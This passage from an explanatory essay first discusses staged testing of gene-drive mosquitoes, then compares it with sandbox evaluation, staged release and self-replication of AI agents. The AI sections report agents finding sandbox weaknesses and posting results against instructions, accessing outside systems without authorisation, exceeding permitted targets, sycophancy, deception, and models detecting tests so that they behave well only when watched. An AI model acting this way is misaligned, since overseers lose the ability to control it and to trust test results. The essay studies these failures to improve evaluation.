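Noble and colleagues concluded that nobody should field-test a standard drive in a region where the target species lives. Others favour a staged approach. In 2018 a scientific working group led by Stephanie James, of the US Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, set out a pathway for using gene-drive mosquitoes against malaria in Africa. It starts with contained laboratory work, then moves to small releases at isolated sites and then to larger ones, with a review before each step. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes has four similar phases: laboratory and cage studies, confined field trials, staged open releases, and monitoring after deployment.

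On paper, this resembles the route that *Wolbachia* took through cages, isolated towns and suburbs, but a disappointing trial would be harder to end. When wMelPop did badly, staff stopped releasing it and it faded. If a drive with no threshold turned out to have a harmful side effect in a village trial, staff could also stop releasing it, but the mosquitoes already carrying it would keep passing it on, and it would spread beyond the village.

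Isolation helps, and supporters of phased testing can reasonably cite it. Few mosquitoes may ever leave a well-chosen island, and even fewer if the drive shrinks the local population. The invasion results also come from models, which can leave out obstacles that real mosquitoes face. Delay could also mean more deaths, since GeneBites estimates that the technology could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year.

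But isolation mostly just delays a drive's escape. An island trial can show whether a drive works before it reaches the mainland, but the island can't be relied on to contain it if the results are bad. The rabbit virus's escape in 1995 showed that officials should judge an open trial as if it were a full release. For a standard drive, that means deciding whether it would be acceptable wherever the species lives, and getting the agreement of the countries concerned.

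Those countries may want different things. New Zealand announced in 2016 that it would eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and was reportedly considering gene drives. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) warned in *Conservation demands safe gene drive* that self-propagating versions could spread by accident, and called for open international discussion. New Zealand's possums came from Australia, where they are native wildlife, and a single stowaway carrying a gene drive back might be enough to spread it there.

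Researchers can learn much without releasing a full drive. In caged populations, they can measure how often the drive copies itself and how quickly resistance appears. They can also release modified mosquitoes that lack the drive to find out how far they fly, how long they live and whether wild females mate with them. These measurements could help them forecast the spread of a drive reasonably well on average. But rare long journeys would also affect its spread, as they did for the toads, and a short trial will seldom detect one.

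### Drives designed to stay local or fade

Another response is to build a drive that can be tested in stages, for example by giving it a threshold frequency below which it does not spread. In *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) note that homing drives have no mechanism to confine them to a target population, and they model toxin-antidote drives, which can have one. A toxin-antidote drive breaks an essential gene and carries a working replacement. Offspring that inherit the broken gene without the replacement may die, which removes competitors of the drive, much as *Wolbachia* removes the young of uninfected females. Other researchers have modelled a confined drive that uses *Wolbachia*'s incompatibility genes.

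A threshold makes a drive slower and more expensive to use, because staff must release enough animals to pass it in every separate population. The threshold can also change with conditions, and for wMelPop it roughly doubled between the wet season and the dry. That change made the strain safer, but a drive with a high threshold in a laboratory might have a lower one in a place where it harms its carriers less. Testers would need to measure this harm under the conditions most favourable to the drive, as well as under typical ones.

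Other drives are meant to die out. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* lists two such designs. A split drive has two parts at separate places in the genome. Only one part gets the boost in inheritance, and it needs the other to work. If carriers of the unboosted part have 10% fewer young, that part will fall to about 12% of its starting frequency after 20 generations (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and the drive will stall. A daisy-chain drive has a series of parts, each of which boosts the next. Nothing boosts the first part, so it disappears, then the second part loses its boost, and so on.

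These designs suit a staged trial much better, because a small release should stay fairly small and end on its own. But they depend on the parts staying separate. A rare DNA rearrangement that let a part boost itself could turn a limited drive into an unlimited one, and this becomes more likely as more animals carry the drive. A trial with a few thousand mosquitoes could easily miss an event that is likely among billions.

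The same paper describes two countermeasures to an unwanted drive. An immunising drive would spread a resistant sequence ahead of it, and a reversal drive would overwrite it. Neither would restore the original population, because the CRISPR machinery would remain in the gene pool. A reversal drive would also have to catch up with the unwanted drive.

### Burkina Faso's halt and the position in 2026

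Target Malaria, an international research consortium, had been following the staged route in Burkina Faso. In 2019 it released sterile modified male mosquitoes. In August 2025 it released fertile males with a modification that makes most of their offspring male. Neither strain had a gene drive, so both were expected to die out. The work was meant to build experience and evidence before anyone considered releasing mosquitoes with one.

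Later that August the government suspended all the project's activities in the country and ordered the modified mosquitoes destroyed. Campaigners had opposed the project for years. The order could take full effect because the project had released only modified mosquitoes that die out on their own. After the release of a self-sustaining gene drive, a similar order could close the laboratory but would not stop the drive from spreading among wild mosquitoes.

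GeneBites reported in October 2026 that Tanzanian scientists had built a gene-drive mosquito. Dickson Lwetoijera leads research on the Transmission Zero project at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute. He told a conference in June that the aim is to make mosquitoes unable to carry or transmit malaria parasites (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026). The British company Oxitec released self-limiting mosquitoes in Djibouti in 2024, and LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announced a study there that should inform larger ones.

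Nobody is known to have released a self-sustaining engineered gene drive into the wild. In November 2026, SciDev.Net's explainer *Malaria control* still described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa". Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. They can get much of it from cage experiments, models and trials of mosquitoes whose modified genes die out, but they would get direct evidence of how a self-sustaining drive spreads between countries only after the decision to release it.

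## How well sandbox tests predict what AI agents do in use

Developers of AI agents can run a test thousands of times in a day, whereas biologists testing an animal for pest control have a few cages or an island and must wait for the animals to breed. Many of the developers' tests are sandbox evaluations, which test an AI system in an isolated or simulated environment before the developer makes it available for real use. These evaluations catch many faults but miss others, partly because people use an agent far more often and in more varied conditions than anyone can test, and partly because some models can detect when they are being tested.

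### What a sandbox evaluation contains

In a sandbox test, the tester gives the agent a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and tools such as a text editor and a command line. The agent typically works on a copy of some code on a machine with little or no internet access, with simulated websites or colleagues if the task needs them. Afterwards a program checks whether the repair works, and a person or another AI model reads the record of the agent's actions, looking for lies or changes to files that were off limits. Some tasks are impossible, so that the tester can see whether the agent admits failure or cheats.

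*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. An agent that breaks into a computer when a tester asks it to may never try this in ordinary work. The toxin tests on snakes had the same limitation, because they could not show whether a snake would attack a toad.

Users ask a deployed agent for things that no tester thought of and connect it to accounts and programs that the sandbox lacked. It may run for days and deal with other companies' agents, and its mistakes can delete real files or spend real money.

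An agent can be much more likely to cause harm in use than in a test simply because it runs for longer. Suppose it has a one in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. The chance of harm is 0.01% in a test of ten steps, but about 2% in a job of 2,000 steps. The chance would be higher if the agent lost track of its instructions as the job went on.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that current tests give unreliable estimates of what AI models can do and how they tend to behave. In one experiment it describes, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. The report also cautions that misbehaviour in experiments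 may not carry over to real use. Sandbox tests can therefore also raise false alarms, as the toxin tests did for many snakes.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

Some failures are so rare that sandbox tests will probably miss them. If an agent misbehaves in one of every million runs, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a billion uses would produce about 1,000 cases.

| Runs | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
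|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | virtually 100% |

Passing every test sets only a loose limit on how often an agent misbehaves. An agent that misbehaved in three of every 10,000 runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Three in 10,000 is therefore the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

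This arithmetic is also valid only if the tests are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Ten thousand variations on one scenario provide much less information than ten thousand independent tests. The 1950 myxoma trials had a similar weakness because they all began in spring.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

A pass-or-fail test does not record how likely a model is to answer a dangerous request. A model might refuse two such requests in a test, even though it would answer one of them once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood the request's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast failures that did not appear in the test.

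Researchers can often calculate how likely a language model is to give a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to fail, because the model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. Nobody could have calculated a toad's chance of making a long journey this way.

Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests will usually contain more dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise along a fairly predictable curve:

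−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k)

Only one request in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n). The constants C and k come from fitting the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula draws on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds once in 100. If the probability keeps rising to its square root with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will succeed one time in ten, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one time in three. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests and seen none succeed could then expect some to succeed in wider use.

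Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability that any one request among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results, was too low 72% of the time.

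They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a bad action, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

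These warnings are useful, but they depend on test requests resembling those in use. People trying to misuse a model change their requests when it refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, whereas going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to hold that far but could not check, and extending a measured trend in this way failed for the toads.

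The method is less proven for agents. Choosing an answer about a shutdown is very different from working for hours with real tools. Researchers also can't easily calculate the probability of a long chain of actions, so they would have to run the agent many times to estimate it.

### Tests built from real conversations

Another approach is to make the tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe doing this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers measured the same misbehaviour in real conversations and compared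 the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. In 13 comparisons, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and one of OpenAI's usual tests, made up of prompts that had previously caused trouble, predicted it in seven. The reported median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5.

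For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. It was more accurate than that forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds. It did better on the kinds whose rates changed substantially, where it was more accurate for eight of 11, and those kinds matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

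The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the software in the simulation and in the live service, rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

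An agent's environment is especially hard to copy because the agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files, websites and other programs that keep changing. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems would make the test realistic, but the agent could then cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Biologists face the same problem with gene drives.

Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record of the job, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some network services. The test used about 120,000 records of work that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent. A separate model then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the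 imitating model didn't have this extra help, that figure was only 11.6%.

That shows the simulation looked realistic to a model, which is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast. But when the researchers used GPT-5.4 to simulate its own work, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use. The work came from employees of one company, and outside users may give agents very different jobs.

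Simulating conversations does not reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A trial with real users can also miss a common fault if nobody is measuring it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a chat model rather than an agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in automated tests and that the small number of users who tried it before the general release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

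OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was too eager to please. It flattered people, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

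OpenAI had no pre-release test for this fault, known as sycophancy. It relied on users' approval as evidence that the update was ready, but its user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because people often like a model that agrees with them. The company had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the training that had kept sycophancy in check.

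A larger trial of the same kind would probably have produced the same result with less uncertainty. OpenAI needed to measure something other than whether users were pleased, or to give more weight to the testers who were uneasy. It has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

### Agents that left their sandboxes

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports agent failures that the company's evaluations had missed. It describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

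In one internal OpenAI test, the agent had to find a faster way to train a small language model. Staff told it to report its results only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already used the method, including an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

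eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and paused its largest planned training run of that type. In September, it disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

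In at least two of these cases, the agent escaped during a test, as the second rabbit virus did on Wardang Island. A developer has to work out before a test what would happen if the sandbox failed. The incidents don't show how often agents misbehave, because the accounts don't give the total number of runs. They also come from one company that chose to publish them, so they don't show whether its agents are worse than other companies' agents.

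OpenAI has turned some failures into new tests. One test, based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it lacked the safeguards used in its public version, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

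That is a large improvement on a kind of failure that had really happened. But even 300 runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%, and an agent might fail differently in another setting. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

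### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well in a sandbox because it has recognised that it is in one. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for this recognition. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes told the testers so.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. When shown records and asked what they were, it identified at least 98.9% of those from each type of ordinary evaluation as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

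A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for safety in 26.8% of cases in evaluations designed to provoke scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It never did so in a set of ordinary programming tests, even though it could identify all the records of those tests as tests when asked.

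Signs that a model is aware of being tested can become more common as training continues. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, an early version of one model showed awareness in 2% of cases and a late version in 20.6%. Forkast reported in September 2026 that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses when the model was set to reason at length. These percentages come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend.

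Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already affected the results of some safety tests. This can make tests underestimate how often rare failures happen. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 10,000 tests, it will fail to recognise about 100 and misbehave in about one of those. The tester will see a rate of one in 10,000, a hundredth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

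A toad cannot work out that someone is measuring how far it travels and stay close to its pen for that reason. An animal may behave differently in a cage than in the wild, but it is responding to hunger or confinement, and biologists can reduce the difference by making the cage more like the wild.

More realistic tests help with AI models too. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. But clues that a conversation is a test may be harder to remove from tests of severe harm, because such situations are rare in ordinary conversations and testers usually have to invent them.

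Researchers also depend on a model's written reasoning to detect awareness of being tested and some kinds of deception. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to read or leaves out important steps. According to Forkast, Williams and a co-author, Tomek Korbak, publicly expressed concern that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If that continues, the measured rate of awareness could fall simply because researchers can detect less of it.

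### A model that failed its tests

Sandbox tests have nevertheless stopped a major release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Beaumont adds that it had become more persistent, which makes an agent more useful but gives it more chances to do something unauthorised.

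The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that delay a model for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors. OpenAI's tests changed its decision about release, whereas Queensland's Bureau planned to release its toads whether or not they bred in the pen.

The decision does not show how accurate the tests were. The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in use. The results also came shortly after the disclosure of several incidents, which may have made OpenAI more cautious about a result it would once have accepted.

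Tests have also led developers to add safeguards without cancelling a release. In 2025 several companies applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, saying that new models had triggered early warnings or that dangerous abilities could not be ruled out. Many companies now publish frameworks that describe what they will do if a model reaches a given level of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain, partly because outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them.

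### Releasing agents in stages

OpenAI argues that developers should first release an agent to a few users, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it, because no fixed set of tests can cover every failure. For example, only some employees had access to its long-running model when the failures appeared, so the company could pause it. Staff built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long jobs. They also added a monitor that checks the whole job rather than each action separately and can pause the work for a user to inspect.

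OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. These results are encouraging, but the replay was small and recreated the original situations imperfectly, and OpenAI was judging its own work.

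A staged release can also find problems that are too rare to show up in the sandbox before they harm many people. If an agent misbehaves once in a million uses, a first stage of three million uses has a 95% chance of producing at least one case, and will produce about three on average. Going straight to a billion uses could produce about 1,000.

That benefit depends on someone noticing the cases and on those cases resembling later ones. GPT-4o's small user trial was a stage too, but OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in it. An agent's first users may also be employees or enthusiasts who give it different work from everyone else. A developer must also be able to withdraw the agent, which is much easier when it runs only on the company's own computers than when other people have copies.

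The harm from each case also matters. A developer could reasonably accept three rude replies in order to find a fault. If a single failure could shut down a hospital's computers, the developer would need strong evidence of safety before the first stage, or would have to keep the agent away from such systems until that evidence existed.

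## Whether AI agents spread, change and resist recall as organisms do

Cane toads multiplied without help, evolved as they spread, and proved impossible to remove. AI agents only partly share these properties. People still do nearly all the copying, and most changes to an agent are deliberate. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and models are getting much better at the steps they would need to copy themselves.

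Writers already compare AI with invasive species, though often loosely. Discoposse's blog post *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* uses the toads mostly as a metaphor for the safety measures that companies add to their models. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* makes the comparison in its headline, but the article compares AI with bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that resist pesticides.

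### OpenClaw's growth in early 2026

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can work with a user's email, calendar and other accounts, and it uses a separate language model, such as Claude or DeepSeek, to decide what to do. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version on 24 November 2025. By 2 March 2026, the project had 247,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub, and people had made 47,700 copies of its code to work on. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* on GitHub's own blog, calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

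The two figures show how quickly interest in an agent can grow after its release, but not how many agents were running. A star takes one click, and someone who copies the code may never use it.

Each OpenClaw agent exists because somebody installed it, connected it to a model and gave it access to their accounts, not because another agent produced it. The number of agents would stop growing if people lost interest, whereas the toads would have kept breeding even if everyone in Queensland had ignored them.

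People can spread software much faster than an animal can travel. The toads took 71 years to reach the western Northern Territory, while a download takes minutes over any distance, so the formulas for an invasion front are of little use for software. Software also has no equivalent of the dry strip south of Broome, where officials can wait for the toads. How fast an agent spreads depends mainly on how many people want it, which a sandbox evaluation does not measure.

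Because people spread these agents, governments can slow the spread by ordering people not to use them. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using OpenClaw, citing security concerns, although several local governments were trying to build an industry around it. A ban on use stops an agent wherever people obey it, whereas Australia's 1935 federal ban on releasing toads had no effect on the toads that were already loose.

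People also copy the models that agents run on. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training, and make more exact copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, describes how someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

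### Models that could copy themselves

An agent that copied itself without human help would be much more like a toad. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for the abilities this would require using RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running.

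AISI thought these models were still unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The test tasks are also simplified, and AISI says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself or would try to do so unprompted.

A modest improvement at each step of copying could determine whether an AI agent spreads. Suppose that making a copy takes four steps, that a model has a 60% chance of completing each one, and that each copy makes five attempts before somebody shuts it down. On average, each copy will produce about 0.65 new ones (5 × 0.6⁴), so the copies will die out, like the fading outbreak of myxomatosis at Rutherglen. If the chance of completing each step rises to 70%, each copy will produce about 1.2 new ones and their number will grow. The real steps vary in difficulty, and people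 would try harder to stop the copies once they noticed them. But testers who see a score rise steadily could miss a sudden change from copies that die out to copies that spread.

Other experiments have come closer to full self-copying. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites a 2025 paper in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and a 2026 paper in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. These results show that the ability exists, but not that agents are spreading this way in ordinary use. The OpenAI agents that escaped their sandboxes acted on outside systems, which is different from setting up lasting copies there.

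A self-copying agent could cause trouble without being especially intelligent. *Modelling the Threat from AI* points out that bacteria, slime moulds and insects acted effectively in their own interests long before anything could think. It argues that machines that sought energy and reproduced could become invasive at well below superintelligent levels. The cane toad supports this point, since its mobility, breeding and poison were enough for it to spread across much of Australia. Current AI systems, however, pursue only goals that people assign.

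### How agents change after release

Toads at the north-western front took decades of breeding to become so fast, but an AI agent can change overnight. Its developer can update the program or switch it to a different model, and anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune them (train them further). The agent may also store notes in its memory, and its owner can give it new tools.

OpenClaw changed a great deal in its first year. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, altered its memory, automations, plugins, security and skills (instructions for particular tasks), according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that 933 people contributed, 569 for the first time. The release included more than 16,000 sets of code changes, about half of all those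 in the project's history. Anyone who had tested OpenClaw before this release would have needed to test it again afterwards.

Deliberate changes are much easier to follow than evolution. The project's public records show who proposed each change to the shared code and when, and the developers can undo a change that causes trouble. Biologists needed years of research to work out how the toads had changed.

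But those records cover only the shared program. An agent's memory and the skills its owner has added will differ from one computer to the next. Security researchers at Cisco found in a test that one skill written by an outsider for OpenClaw sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge, a problem that a test of the standard program would have missed.

AI agents can also pass on what they learn. A toad that finds a good route to water cannot pass that knowledge to its tadpoles, but people can copy an agent's notes or fine-tuned weights into any number of new agents. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives this as one reason AI could evolve faster than living things. Another is that an AI system could improve itself by design, without waiting for a useful mutation.

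### Has anyone seen selection like the toads'?

Spatial sorting produced faster toads because the toads that had travelled farthest bred with one another. For something similar to happen in AI, agents would have to copy themselves over many generations, pass on their differences, and leave more copies if they were better at spreading. There is no good evidence that this has happened outside isolated experiments.

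Programs have evolved inside computer simulations. In Tierra, a simulation that predates today's language models, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such systems have produced parasites, deception and arms races without anyone choosing which programs survived.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels fear that real AI systems could go the same way. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, distinguishes two kinds of evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems to copy. In an "ecosystem" scenario, the systems best at getting copied become more common whether or not anyone wants them.

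The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that all of today's AI belongs in the first group. He discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from its archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues think such methods are gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tasks, so people still decide what counts as success.

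He is right about who sets the tasks, but breeders can get traits they did not intend, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. Such a trait can still be harmful, even if it is much easier to correct than one that helps a wild population spread.

Müller and colleagues also argue that once a model's weights are public, hobbyists, competitors and criminals can act as breeders alongside companies by choosing which versions to copy. Some will want a model that evades filters or helps them attack computers. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with different aims, bred plants and animals in this way without producing a single selfish type. This is a good reply as long as every copy needs a person who wants it, but it would not apply to an agent that could make copies nobody wanted.

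The same condition matters for another of their warnings, that any imperfect attempt at control favours whatever escapes it. Suppose one copy in 1,000 can evade a search that removes 90% of the others. After three searches, only about two copies in every 1,000 will remain, and about half of those will be able to evade the search. The searches have nearly succeeded if the remaining copies cannot multiply, but if they can, they will soon replace the lost copies, and far more of the new population will be able to evade the search.

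### Whether people can breed AI for obedience

Farmers have bred animals to be easier to control over thousands of years, and Boudry expects that companies can do the same with AI. Müller and colleagues object that farmers mostly selected traits such as the colour of fur or the taste of milk, which do not affect whether people can control the animals. They say companies select AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

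A chess program is weak evidence of how AI agents will behave, because it can only choose moves. OpenAI's long-running model could do much more, and it looked for ways around restrictions. OpenAI noticed this and added safeguards, as Boudry would predict. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers will keep noticing such behavior.

Müller and colleagues reply that developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and so will miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but adds that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. Unlike dogs, however, some models can detect when they are being tested, so a developer who keeps the versions that behave best in tests may keep some that behave well only in tests.

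Boudry also denies that current models deceive anyone for their own benefit. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, but a released model gains no copies by misleading a user. That seems correct for most models after release. The link between deceiving and being copied is stronger during development, because test results influence which version a company releases and builds on. Still, a company chooses among a few versions, whereas natural selection acts on millions of animals over many generations.

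Other researchers have suggested ways to measure how close AI is to evolving. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" of both the model and the whole system around it. This would help regulators decide when to control how a system is copied. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Population models work best with population counts, as they did for the toads, but nobody has a reliable count of the copies of a downloaded model.

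### Recalling a hosted model and a downloaded one

A hosted model runs only on computers its provider controls, so the provider can withdraw it from everyone, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. Withdrawing an agent such as OpenClaw is more complicated, because the program runs on the user's computer and the model may run elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Who can stop it | Who can correct a fault in the model |
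|---|---|---|
| The provider runs both the agent and the model | The provider | The provider |
| OpenClaw with a hosted model | The user, or the provider by cutting off access | The provider |
| OpenClaw with downloaded weights | Whoever controls the computer | Whoever controls the computer |

A user can also move from the second arrangement to the third. If a provider cut off an OpenClaw agent for misbehaving, its owner could connect it to another company's model or to downloaded weights, and the agent might keep running with the same memory and tools.

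A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but cannot make anyone install it. AISI adds that users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's training to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off any separate program that monitors it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September 2026 report by an American AI company that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committee says that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

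### How long would it take to remove Chinese models?

The joint House report came out on 20 November 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the Homeland Security Committee, had begun the investigation in April, according to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models.

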